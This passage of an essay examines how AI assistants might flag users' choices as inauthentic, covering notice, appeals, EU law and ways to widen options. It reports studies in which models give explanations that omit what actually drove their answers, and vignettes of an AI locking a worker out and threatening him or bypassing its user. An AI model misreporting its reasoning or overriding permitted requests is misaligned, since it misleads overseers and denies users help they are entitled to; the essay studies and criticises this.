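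Users could find out which model had answered, which is only part of one of the five items in a usable notice. They could read a general description of the criterion on OpenAI's website, but the criterion had broadened between the announcement and Turley's statement. They didn't learn which of their words had triggered a switch, and they couldn't reverse the switch.

OpenAI had serious reasons for acting. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A notice about classifiers could be cruel at such a moment, and the people most at risk might be the first to opt out. These are good reasons to act first in an emergency and explain afterwards, but they are much weaker reasons for switching models without telling the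 user whenever someone writes about a sensitive topic.

The company also estimated that a further group, again about 0.15 percent of weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. It trained its models to encourage these users' connections with other people. In a footnote, it accepted that catching enough of these rare conversations means tolerating some false positives, but it didn't give a rate. Clinicians who graded the models' answers often differed on whether an answer was desirable, agreeing 71 to 77 percent of the time.

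OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had given two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It didn't give attachment as a reason, although OpenAI had earlier listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Individual subscribers couldn't reverse the withdrawal this time. OpenAI said Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

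The protests were partly about who decides what users want, as well as affection for the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts in August 2025 and found language of attachment in about 27 percent of the posts and of practical dependence in about 13 percent. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

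In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 29 percent cited users' rights and fair treatment. About a third of the posts about rights gave no other reason. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and collecting them by hashtag selected for campaigners, so these shares are rough and don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

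OpenAI has a better process for a different judgment, ChatGPT's prediction of whether an adult account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users get an email and a prompt in the app when an updated prediction moves them into the teen version. They can see their age category in their settings and dispute it with a selfie or an identity document through an outside company. The teen protections stay on until the dispute succeeds. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports the main complaint, that adults misclassified as teens must hand over more personal details to correct the mistake.

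Keeping protections on while a user disputes a judgment about her age makes sense, because she may be a child, and if she is an adult she can prove it. Neither reason applies to an adult's wish to resign. But the email, the visible category and the way to dispute it would also work for a flag about authenticity.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which announced safety summaries in May, doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct them. A model writes these short notes about earlier signs of risk involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. The notes last for a limited time. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some presumably contain mistakes.

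### A diagnosis that every denial confirms

An appeal is useless if the model treats the appeal itself as evidence that the preference is inauthentic. Suppose the woman presses "Not true of me" and adds that this is her own decision. If the model judges that she has absorbed her in-laws' opinion too deeply to notice, it can reply that a woman in that condition would say the same thing. If she had agreed with the flag, the model would have taken that as confirmation too.

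This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. Let H be the claim that her wish isn't her own, and suppose she either denies it (D) or admits it (A). Then

P(H) = P(D) × P(H | D) + P(A) × P(H | A)

The probability of H before she answers is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible answer. So if her denial makes H more likely, her admission has to make H less likely.

In the earlier example of a million conversations, a denial could prove little. If everyone who didn't express doubt when asked denied the judgment, the deniers would include 190 people the classifier had flagged correctly and about 8,995 it had flagged wrongly. A denial would therefore lower the chance that the flag was right from 4.5 percent to about 2 percent.

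Suppose the suspicious model is right about how people behave, and 99 percent of people with inauthentic preferences deny it, compared with 90 percent of other people. A denial would raise the chance that a preference is inauthentic only from 4.5 to 5 percent, because nearly everyone with an authentic preference would deny it too. An admission would lower the chance to about 0.5 percent, so a woman who said "you're right, this isn't really what I want" would give the model a reason to think it was what she wanted.

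A designer can prevent this with a rule:

The system never counts a user's denial, or the way she makes it, as evidence that her preference is inauthentic. Before acting on a judgment, it records at least one thing she could realistically say or show that would make it withdraw the judgment. If it can't identify one, it drops the judgment.

"The manner of it" covers anger, repetition and long silences. The rule should also cover training, so that nobody later uses her objection as an example of how an inauthentic user sounds. Under the rule, the system can still respond to new facts, such as a threat from her husband.

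*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that research on AI companions supports interpreting the #keep4o protests as "an attachment-driven grief reaction" rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its withdrawal. This may be true of some protesters. But if opposing the withdrawal is enough to show the influence, someone who merely wanted the tool he had paid for has no way to challenge that judgment.

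Someone who attributes users' preference for GPT-4o to grief could say in advance what evidence would count against that view. If users could pick out GPT-4o's answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred those answers for their work, grief would explain less of the preference. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* takes a step toward such a test by setting out to measure what users claimed about the models.

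The temptation will grow as systems try to infer motives that people haven't noticed in themselves. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups observations of a person's computer use and repeatedly combines them into broader conclusions about why she acts that way. On scales from −3 to 3, its inferences scored higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 compared with −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). Zhao and colleagues admit that the system tends to overinterpret, and one participant found its conclusions "dramatized".

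When a system tells a user something she supposedly hasn't realised about herself, her failure to recognise it doesn't show whether it is true. The system in *Behavior Latticing* stores links from each conclusion to the observations that support it, which would help her challenge the conclusion. She could dispute a particular link ("I closed that document because the baby woke up") without having to prove anything about her hidden motives.

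### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A notice that names a criterion and quotes the user's words can still be false, because a language model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

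In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested explanations more systematically by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily honest.

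The same failure would be serious here. A model might doubt the woman's wish because of her surname or religion, then report that it had noticed signs of family pressure. She would then use her appeal to dispute a reason that played no part in the decision. Newer models may do better, though, and a hint in an exam question is different from a flag on a resignation letter.

The charity can test a reason before putting it in the notice, and shouldn't just ask the model to explain itself and paste in the answer. If the notice cites her remark about her in-laws, the system can remove that remark and rerun the classifier, several times if the results vary. If the flag stays, the remark wasn't necessary for it, and the notice shouldn't present it as the cause. Reviewers can also change the surname and see whether a flag appears.

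A program should use the system's logs to write the part of the notice that describes what the system did. ChatGPT is supposed to name the active model on request, but a label from the router would be more reliable because it wouldn't depend on the user asking or the model answering correctly. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes that a contestable system also come with a formal specification of the constraints each part must satisfy. If the specification forbids using religion as evidence, a user who thinks the system broke that rule can complain without having to reconstruct the model's reasoning.

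### What European law requires

European Union law gives people rights to explanations and appeals, but the main ones fit this situation badly.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, which an invented rationale wouldn't provide.

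Moving advice about leave above a letter is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It would be more likely to apply if an agent refused to send the woman's resignation and she missed a deadline, or if the charity used the flag to decide who got a lawyer. Other parts of the GDPR have no such threshold. If the charity stores a flag, she can generally ask for a copy of it under Article 15 and for the correction of inaccurate data under Article 16. These rights help little if the system makes its judgment, changes the reply and stores nothing.

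Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems listed in the Act, with some exceptions. The list includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, but would not normally include an assistant that drafts a letter for its user. It also includes emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, which excludes reading distress from typed messages. Article 86 does not give people a way to reverse the decision.

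Article 86's right to an explanation was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and the first are now due on 2 December 2027. The right will probably have little practical effect before then.

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024, and earlier to the largest platforms. When a hosting service restricts a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 requires the service to tell the user which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated means and how to seek redress. This makes Article 17 a useful template for the charity's notice. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months and forbids them to decide those complaints solely by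 automated means.

These duties protect what users post, so they don't cover a draft letter that the assistant produced. The Act is more relevant to the recommender that stops showing the woman articles by mothers who were glad they left work. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in their terms, and Article 38 requires the very largest platforms to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither article requires the platform to tell her that it has started to doubt what she wants. Small companies are exempt from most of the platform duties.

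The charity would therefore have to provide most of the notice and the appeal voluntarily for a flag that only changes the order of a private reply. It can promise both in its terms of service, so that members have something in writing to rely on if it stops providing them.

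## Widening the user's options before overriding a choice

A successful appeal removes the flag but doesn't change the woman's circumstances. If she is resigning because no nursery near her opens before eight, she still has no nursery that opens early enough after the charity stops doubting her. Widening her options means adding alternatives she can actually take, while keeping the one she chose available. This helps her whether or not her wish is her own, which matters because the system usually can't tell.

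### From writing the letter to doing something else

Capacity law requires anyone acting for another person to first consider a less restrictive course. An assistant can follow the same principle with the resignation letter. The table lists the assistant's possible responses, starting with the least intrusive.

| Response | What the assistant does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Writes the warm, final letter | She asked for it |
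| Comply and add information | Writes the letter and mentions that her contract may require her to repay some maternity pay | The fact bears on her decision, and she may not know it |
| Comply and add alternatives | Writes the letter and offers to draft a request for a year's leave | The alternative is real and would serve a reason she has given |
| Ask for a pause | Gives her the letter and suggests sending it tomorrow | Sending it is hard to undo, and a day could make a difference, because she could sleep or hear from a nursery |
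| Decline | Tells her that it won't write the letter, and why | Writing it would contribute to serious harm that no milder response could prevent |
| Act otherwise | Does something she didn't ask for, such as holding back an email or contacting someone | She authorised it in advance, or a life is in immediate danger |

She gets her letter under any of the first four responses, and none requires the assistant to decide whether her wish is authentic. Declining is a much bigger step than suggesting a pause, because it leaves her without the letter.

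When a milder response fails, an assistant needs a new reason to try a stronger one, such as learning that the user is in danger. If a user reads about taking leave and still wants to resign, she has considered the alternative and turned it down. An assistant that then suggested a pause, and refused to help when she declined to wait, would be treating her persistence as the problem.

A mild response can also become severe. Khader uses the term "hard paternalism" for paternalism that attaches heavy burdens to what a person has chosen. By that definition, an assistant could practice hard paternalism without refusing anything, if it made the woman read four screens about leave and tick a box before showing her the letter. A reviewer can check for this by comparing how long she takes to get her letter with how long a man resigning to join a competitor takes to get his.

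### Options without compulsion

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) distinguishes a capability, which is an opportunity to do or be something, from a functioning, which is actually doing or being it. In an example she borrows from Sen, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are in the same nutritional state, but only the person fasting could eat.

Two mothers at home with their babies have different options if one could return to her job and the other has no job to return to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that having valuable options matters whether or not a person takes them up. If a charity persuades an employer to offer a mother a year's leave, it has therefore helped her even if she then resigns. A charity that judged its success by how many members stayed in work would overlook this benefit, and its staff would soon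 have a reason to pressure members to stay.

Nussbaum thinks governments should aim at capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees about health and thinks the state should use its power to make people live healthily. Nussbaum replies that promoting health differs morally from promoting the capability for health, because only promoting the capability respects how people choose to live.

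She makes a few exceptions. Governments may require children to go to school, since adult capabilities depend on it, and they should prohibit slavery even when someone enters it by voluntary contract. Neither exception applies to an adult who wants to leave a job.

Choices that use up a person's future options are harder for this view to handle. Nussbaum regards selling one's organs, taking hard drugs and playing very risky sports as matters on which reasonable people disagree. Resigning is much less drastic, but Nussbaum also notes that people can lose abilities they have no opportunity to use. After ten years at home, the woman may have lost the confidence to apply for any job. The assistant therefore has good reason to help her keep a way back to work, perhaps by suggesting that she ask her manager for a reference or keep a professional registration active. She can do both and still resign,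 so the risk isn't a reason to withhold the letter.

Khader reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader thinks a choice can be rational even when an adaptive preference motivates it, and outsiders should then change only the conditions. If the nursery's opening hours are the obstacle, the assistant should help the woman find a childminder who starts at seven, and it has no reason to try to change her ambition.

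Khader also explains why encouraging people to defy a norm can be bad advice. Oppressed people often have to choose between their own well-being and opposing the subordination of their group, and those who defy a norm alone tend to suffer for it without changing the norm. Suppose the woman's mother-in-law will stop looking after the baby if the woman goes back to work. Urging her to stand up for working mothers would ask her to suffer for other people's sexism. A nursery place would reduce the harm to her, and she could then decide for herself whether she wanted the argument.

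### Which options are real

Listing alternatives may not widen a user's options. In London and Heidari's model of assistance, a resource is accessible only if a person can convert what she already has into it, for example by spending money or going to a library. Information is also a resource in the model, so telling someone about an option can increase her freedom, but only if she can reach the option from where she is.

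Suppose a part-time job would pay the woman 900 pounds a month and the nursery would cost 1,100, so she would lose 200 pounds a month by working. If she has no savings and nobody to help her, she can't take the job, even though it is on the assistant's list. If the charity paid 300 pounds a month towards the nursery, she would be 100 pounds a month better off by working, and the job would become an option. The assistant might help by knowing that the grant exists and filling in the form.

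Nussbaum's distinction between two kinds of capability makes the same limit clearer. Internal capabilities are developed traits and skills, such as the confidence to speak in a meeting. Combined capabilities are those traits and skills together with the social, political and economic conditions that let the person use them. An assistant can do a fair amount to strengthen the woman's internal capabilities, for instance by helping her rehearse a conversation with her manager. But if the firm refuses all part-time work, rehearsing won't get her part-time hours.

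An assistant can rarely give her money, safety or time directly, but it can save her some time by checking whether she qualifies for help with childcare. With her permission, an agent could also write to ten nurseries and report which have places. The charity can do more because it has money to spend. Before paying for a classifier that might be wrong about two members in three, it should work out how many hours of childcare the same money would buy.

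A person may be able to afford an option but still be penalized for choosing it. Khader describes Stoljar's recent view as requiring that people be able to go against oppressive norms without loss. Few options in an ordinary family would meet that standard, since even a generous husband may show displeasure. It is still worth asking the woman what she would lose by choosing an alternative and who would penalize her, because she knows this and the assistant doesn't.

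Before the assistant describes something as an option, it should know whether the user could afford it, whether it would be available in time, and whether anyone with the authority to offer it has done so. If the assistant doesn't know, it should say so: "Some employers offer a career break. I don't know whether yours does, but I can draft a question to HR."

### What her choice shows once she has more options

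Widening a user's options can also help test whether a preference is adaptive. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if the person might be persuaded to change it in better conditions. A designer might therefore improve the conditions and see whether the person's choice changes, though the results are less informative than they seem.

| Options before | Options after | What she does | What a reviewer may infer |
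|---|---|---|---|
| Resign, or return full-time next month | The same, plus a year's leave that her employer has confirmed | Takes the leave | She was probably settling for the best option she thought she had |
| Resign, or return full-time next month | The same, plus a year's leave that her employer has confirmed | Resigns | The lack of leave probably wasn't her main reason |
| Resign, or return full-time next month | The same, plus leave that the assistant has mentioned but nobody has offered | Resigns | Almost nothing, since her real options may be unchanged |
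| Resign, or return without childcare | The same, plus a nursery place that the charity pays for | Returns for three months, then resigns | She has tried working with childcare and prefers to leave this job, though a better job might have suited her |
| Resign, or return full-time next month | The same, plus confirmed leave that the assistant recommends three times | Takes the leave | She may have wanted it, or she may have given in to the assistant |

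If she takes the leave, her earlier wish to resign may still have been her own. Her ranking of the options may not have changed, as Baber argued about Vasanti. She may always have preferred leave to resigning, and resigning to going back next month. She meant it when she asked for the letter, given the options she believed she had.

If she still resigns, that doesn't prove her wish is authentic either. She may have turned down the leave because she wants to be at home for good, or because her in-laws objected to the leave too. Babbitt's version of the Deferential Wife would turn down any number of good options.

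What we can infer when someone sticks with a choice after being offered an alternative depends on the theory we use. Suppose 100 members want to resign and all get a genuine offer of leave. Ten are like the Deferential Wife and refuse it, and half of the other 90 accept. Of the 55 who still resign, ten (18 percent) have a preference that Babbitt would question. That is up from 10 percent before the offer, so on her view persisting is weak evidence that something is wrong. Under Khader's definition, persisting is evidence that the preference isn't adaptive.

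As with a denial, the system must not count every possible result against her, so the designer should decide in advance what it would mean if she accepted or refused the leave.

The test is more useful for finding out what is wrong with the options. If 40% of members resign in the year before the charity introduces childcare grants and only 15% resign the year after, childcare costs were probably forcing many of them out. The charity would have to check that nothing else, such as the local job market, had changed. But it would learn something it could act on without deciding which members had inauthentic preferences.

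If nobody takes up a new option, the charity should check that people can use it. Nussbaum remarks that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them. If nobody applies for the grant in a year, the members may all be content at home, or they may be unable to get their husbands' signatures, which the form asks for.

### When more options do harm

In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?*, Gerald Dworkin (1982) argued that an extra option can hurt people even if they are free to ignore it. Deciding takes time and effort, and people become responsible for what they could have decided differently. For example, when a test can show before birth that a child will have a genetic condition, parents can face pressure to take it and blame for an outcome that used to be nobody's choice.

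David Velleman (1992) took the argument further in *Against the Right to Die*, which is about legalising euthanasia. If someone invites you to dinner, you can accept or decline, but you can no longer be absent by default. Similarly, a patient who has the option of dying can no longer stay alive without having chosen to, and others may expect her to justify the choice. Having the option could leave her worse off even if she makes the best possible decision.

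Much less is at stake in a resignation, but the mechanism is the same. Suppose the woman wants to be at home and has told her husband that the firm doesn't allow part-time work. If the assistant finds that it does, he may press her to work three days a week and keep doing all the housework. Another member wants to go back to work and has been telling her in-laws that the firm won't hold her job past the summer. If the assistant found that the firm offers a two-year career break, she would lose her best excuse. Both women would have good reason to wish the assistant hadn't looked for other options.

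The assistant should still tell people about their options, since the women who would welcome the leave probably outnumber those whom it would expose to pressure, but that risk affects how it should do so. It can ask "Would you like to hear about other arrangements?" before listing any, and accept "no" without asking why. It should give the user the information privately. An agent shouldn't contact her employer about part-time work unless she has asked it to, because she can't withdraw an enquiry that her manager has already mentioned to her husband.

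Khader has a related objection to treating options as good in themselves. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she denies in her 2011 book that more choices or income empower people unless they lead to greater flourishing. One of her cases is a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she has started to earn. Cudd agrees with the general point but finds the example troubling because it makes the woman's prospects depend on how a violent man reacts. Cudd would both increase the woman's income and reduce the violence.

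Cudd is right about what ought to happen. But an assistant helping the woman find a job can't reduce the violence today, and she will be at home with her husband tonight. Until someone can protect her, she needs to be the one who decides whether earning is worth the risk.

New options can also disturb people without physically harming them. Khader considers Diana Meyers's discussion of "identity conflict crises", in which changed circumstances bring a person's commitments into conflict. Lydia, the lawyer who straightens her hair for her career, has thought of herself as both ambitious and morally decent, partly because she believes it is admirable not to fuss about small things. If her profession began to reward women for opposing sexism, she might no longer see her compliance as decent, and might be unsure what she wanted. Khader doesn't think the risk of such a crisis settles whether to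 make these changes.

The woman might feel something similar if resigning became her own decision rather than what mothers in her family do. An assistant can't prevent that, but it can avoid adding to it by not describing the alternative as what a confident woman would choose.

### How long the list should be

A list of options can also be too long to use. The best-known evidence is a grocery shop experiment reported in *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). About 30 percent of the customers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3 percent of those who stopped at a display of 24.

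Later research found that longer lists of options don't reliably put people off. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero, but results varied a great deal between studies, with people put off by a longer list in some and preferring it in others.

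In *Choice overload*, a meta-analysis of 99 observations covering 7,202 participants, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) identified four factors that made overload more likely: complicated options, a difficult decision task, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and the goal of choosing something, which is harder than browsing.

Most of this research is about consumer goods, and choosing one is quite different from deciding to leave a job. Still, a new mother comparing kinds of leave has to choose between complicated options in little time, and she may not be sure what she wants. An assistant should probably show her two or three alternatives that fit what she has said, and offer more if she asks. No study supports a particular number for her situation, so the charity should try lists of different lengths with its members and ask which helped.

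### Steering and teaching

An assistant that shows two or three alternatives can steer the user by which ones it picks, even if it describes each one accurately. If a woman wants to resign and the assistant lists unpaid leave, part-time work and a career break, all three keep her employed. The list leaves out resigning now and retraining later, or resigning and asking her husband to put some of his salary in her name. The alternatives should follow from what she says she wants, and at least one should make her original choice work better.

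The order in which the system presents options also matters. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) popularised the idea that rearranging a choice can change people's behaviour without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. Putting a finished request for leave above the resignation letter a user asked for is a nudge in this sense. No arrangement is entirely neutral, as supporters point out, because something has to come first, but a designer can still choose an order for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, the system can put what the user asked for first and list the alternatives below it in random order.

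*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) contrasts nudges with boosts, which improve a person's own ability to decide. For instance, a boost might teach her to read medical statistics as "3 people in 1,000" rather than as a percentage of a percentage. Because she has learnt something, the effect can last after the teaching stops and carry over to other decisions. A boost also requires her cooperation, so it is harder to impose without her knowledge.

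For the woman who is resigning, the difference could look like this:

| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | Shows the leave request first, already filled in | Shows her how to work out what she would keep from each job after childcare, tax and travel |
| What she needs to do | Nothing | Spend ten minutes on it with her own figures |
| What she has afterwards | A request for leave that she may or may not want | A calculation she can repeat when the baby is two |
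| How it can go wrong | She accepts it because it was there | She is too tired to do it, or the method leaves out what she cares about |

Boosts fit the aim of widening options better because they add to her internal capabilities and leave the outcome to her. But they aren't neutral. A worksheet that compares salaries assigns no value to time with a baby unless she adds it herself, so the charity should ask its members what to include.

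Boosts are also harder for people with little time or energy. A mother with a quiet hour while her baby sleeps can do the sums, but one who is up at three in the morning may only want the letter. If she skips the exercise, the assistant should still write the letter, or the boost becomes another obstacle to resigning.

### How people react to an AI that restricts them

Few studies have examined what people think when an AI system refuses a request for the user's own good. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who weren't experts in AI and showed them seven invented exchanges with a chatbot. In one, a worker asks for entertainment. The AI has analysed the worker's activity and blocks everything unrelated to work for 48 hours so that the worker will meet a deadline. When the worker objects and mentions a right to rest, the AI refuses and threatens further restrictions.

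Of the 28 participants, 21 called this bad behaviour and the other seven had mixed or uncertain views. They complained most often of domination, and next most often that the AI assumed powers it shouldn't have. One participant compared it to a baby monitor with a stick. Others complained about its tone, or that it hadn't done what the worker asked. Many said they would walk away from it.

The interviews can't show how common these opinions are, because Banks's sample was small and leaned liberal. Banks also analysed the answers alone. The exchange combined a refusal, a lockout and a threat with film-villain language, such as "Conformity to my plan is the only way forward." A polite refusal with an explanation might have bothered people much less.

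The reasons for the mixed verdicts are more useful than the count. Most of the seven were unsure whether the worker had asked for the restriction or a manager had approved it, and even some who condemned the AI said their judgment would depend on that. The user's own prior consent seems a better excuse than a manager's approval. The assistant could remind the woman of her own instruction if she had set up a night's delay herself, but if the charity had imposed it, she could fairly make the same complaint as Banks's participants.

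In another exchange, a military AI bypasses the person who asked for its analysis and sends it to more senior officers. Of 28 participants, 20 called this bad and five had mixed views, generally because the AI seemed to be acting for safety. Some people may therefore tolerate an assistant that bypasses its user in an emergency, but five of 28 is too few to justify doing so routinely. A chatbot that contacted the woman's sister about her resignation would not be responding to an emergency.

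### When an override is easiest to defend

Imminent serious harm is the best reason for an override. Suppose the woman writes that she intends to kill herself this weekend and wants the resignation letter ready so that she doesn't inconvenience her manager. The assistant should stop working on the letter, tell her so, and focus on her safety. It can ask whether she is in immediate danger and help her reach emergency services, a crisis line or someone she trusts.

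This doesn't depend on a theory of which of her preferences are authentic, because the harm would be permanent, may be hours away, and would end every other option she has. It also doesn't matter that the classifier would be wrong about most resignation letters, because she has said what she intends to do. If the only evidence is that she sounds sad, the assistant should ask how she is and still write the letter.

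Coercion by someone else is the other strong case, but refusing may be the wrong response to it. Suppose she writes, "He won't let me leave the room until I've sent this." Even on Narayan's minimal standard, the decision to resign isn't hers. But if the assistant refuses, the man may hurt her, and he could type a resignation himself in a minute. An injury can't be undone, while her employer might let her withdraw a letter she sent under threat.

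She probably knows better than anyone what he will do if the letter doesn't appear. Coercion undermines her consent to resigning, but she can still judge how to stay safe that evening. The assistant should therefore write the letter if she still asks for it, and ask what would help if she can safely read a reply. An agent with access to her email faces the same problem, since an unexplained delay in sending could put her in danger. Contacting the police without her agreement may also make things worse, so the charity should decide with domestic violence specialists when a trained person should take over.

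Any override needs several things to go with it:

- The assistant tells her what it has refused or done, and why, as soon as she can safely hear it.
- It gives her something she can use now, such as a person who will answer the phone tonight or a place to stay. A refusal alone leaves her with one option fewer.
- It holds back only what is dangerous. If the danger lies in sending the letter tonight, she can still have the draft.
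- The override ends when the danger does, or at a fixed time if nobody renews it, and she can then have the letter without arguing for it again.
- A person reviews what happened and hears her account of whether it helped.

The user is also entitled to respect throughout. Nussbaum thinks governments should offer opportunities and let people decline them, with one exception, which is that respect should never be optional. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, then treats those who pay it back with respect and humiliates those who keep it. An assistant would be making respect conditional in a similar way if it were kind to women who accepted its advice and curt with those who still wanted to resign.

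## One case taken through every step, and how to audit the results

The following case is invented. Helen uses the charity's service, which now also advises people who look after relatives. Her firm has offered her a job as area manager. She writes that she needs to turn it down to care for her husband's parents, who can't manage alone. "We could pay a carer," she adds, "but it's a wife's place to do it." She mentions that her doctor isn't happy about her back. She wants a gracious email to her boss that doesn't sound as if she might change her mind.

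A general-purpose assistant that doesn't judge authenticity would write the email and perhaps mention lifting equipment. But the charity's members have approved a rule for carers. It lets the model flag a wish to turn down work as possibly inauthentic if the plan threatens the member's basic well-being and she seems to have absorbed someone else's view of her duty. Helen's back and her remark about a wife's place are enough for a flag.

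| Step | What the system knows | What it must not infer | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to judge | Helen joined a service that told her it questions some wishes | That she wants it to question every decision | That the rule was active for her account |
| Apply the members' criteria | She has a bad back and thinks caring is a wife's place | That her husband or in-laws gave her this idea | The version of the rule and the phrases that triggered it |
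| Rule out other explanations | The couple could pay a carer, so money may not be the obstacle | Her religion, or who would do the lifting | The questions her message leaves unanswered |
| Weigh the evidence | Flags under this rule are often wrong, and she will send the email herself | That a second model's agreement confirms the flag | The decision to ask one question and leave the email alone |
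| Ask her | Whatever she chooses to answer | That a short answer, or none, means doubt | The exact question, and her answer if she gives one |
| Tell her and let her object | Whether she has objected | That an objection confirms the flag | When it sent the notice, any objection and what changed |
| Widen her options | Nothing about her firm's policies | That she could defer the job or do it part-time | The options it offered and their order |

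Helen may love her parents-in-law, or she may be repaying help they once gave her. Because the model can't rule these explanations out, the flag leads only to a question. She sees nothing of the first four steps. The reply begins:

> You mentioned your back. Would you like ideas about who could do the lifting, or would you rather not discuss it? Your email is below either way.
>
> Dear Sam, thank you for offering me the area manager's job. I'm turning it down because I'll be caring for my husband's parents. I've enjoyed working with you and look forward to carrying on in my present role.

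The notice about the flag comes after the email. The email leaves out "I hope you'll keep me in mind", a polite closing that a model might add. Helen asked the assistant not to suggest that she might reconsider, so adding that line because of the flag would be a silent override. If she wants ideas, the assistant can tell her about hoists and paid help. It can also offer to draft a question about whether the firm would hold the job for six months.

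### What a model assumes about women and care

A model's advice may reflect assumptions about Helen's priorities before she mentions her family. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer. The larger of their two experiments used 80,000 queries to compare candidates who differed only in whether their names and pronouns marked them as women or men. They told the models nothing about the candidates' families or preferences.

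The models ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. Their odds of giving remote work or parental leave a higher priority were more than twice as great for women, while they ranked share options and relocation help higher for men. All four models also suggested lower target salaries for women, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model.

Born and colleagues argue that even if women do, on average, care more about flexible work, applying that average to a woman who has revealed nothing about herself is discrimination. They add that workplaces shape these preferences. If women ask for flexibility partly because they expect to do the caregiving, a model that learns from their requests will recommend flexibility to the next woman and so help keep the preference going.

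This bias could make a model accept Helen's plan too readily, while the charity's rule could make it too suspicious. A reviewer can check for both errors by sending the same message from a man who thinks it is a husband's place to care for his wife's parents. The reviewer can't predict the result from the study, because it covered American job negotiations in English and used stereotypically white names.

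Knowing more about Helen wouldn't necessarily help. The system that Zhao and colleagues built to infer people's motives treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem because it competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed but disagreed that this was bad. Another participant thought several conclusions about her were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. A system that had observed Helen only in the fortnight after her father-in-law's fall might similarly conclude that she had no ambitions of her own.

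### If her husband reads her messages

Suppose Helen also writes that her husband reads her messages and controls her pay. The email to her boss should stay the same, though nearly everything else changes, because a hint in the email that she might reconsider could put her in danger when her husband reads it.

Any assistant should respond to a report like this, so it no longer matters whether the service judges authenticity. The service should follow a procedure that the charity has worked out with domestic violence specialists, not the members' rule about duty. Helen's statement that "we" could pay a carer no longer shows that she has this option, because her husband decides how they spend the money. She may also have written the remark about a wife's place for him to read.

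The evidence is also stronger because Helen has reported the control herself, so the model doesn't have to infer it from her tone. Her report doesn't show that he is making her refuse the job. She may be refusing because he would take the extra pay anyway, or because she fears how he would react to longer hours. The model can recognise that she may need help without determining which is true.

Helen's husband would see any question, helpline number or notice in the chat. If she gave the charity a safe contact method when she joined, a trained person should use it. Otherwise the visible reply should contain only the email, and the specialists should have decided in advance what happens next.

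The charity also has to protect the record, because Helen's husband could log in as her and ask for a copy of everything the service holds about her. The charity should keep what she disclosed out of her ordinary account history and confirm any such request with her through the safe route.

The options worth offering also differ. She may need a bank account he can't reach, or somewhere to stay. The promotion might help her leave if the firm could pay her wages into the new account. The trained person can discuss this with her, but nobody should contact her employer unless she agrees.

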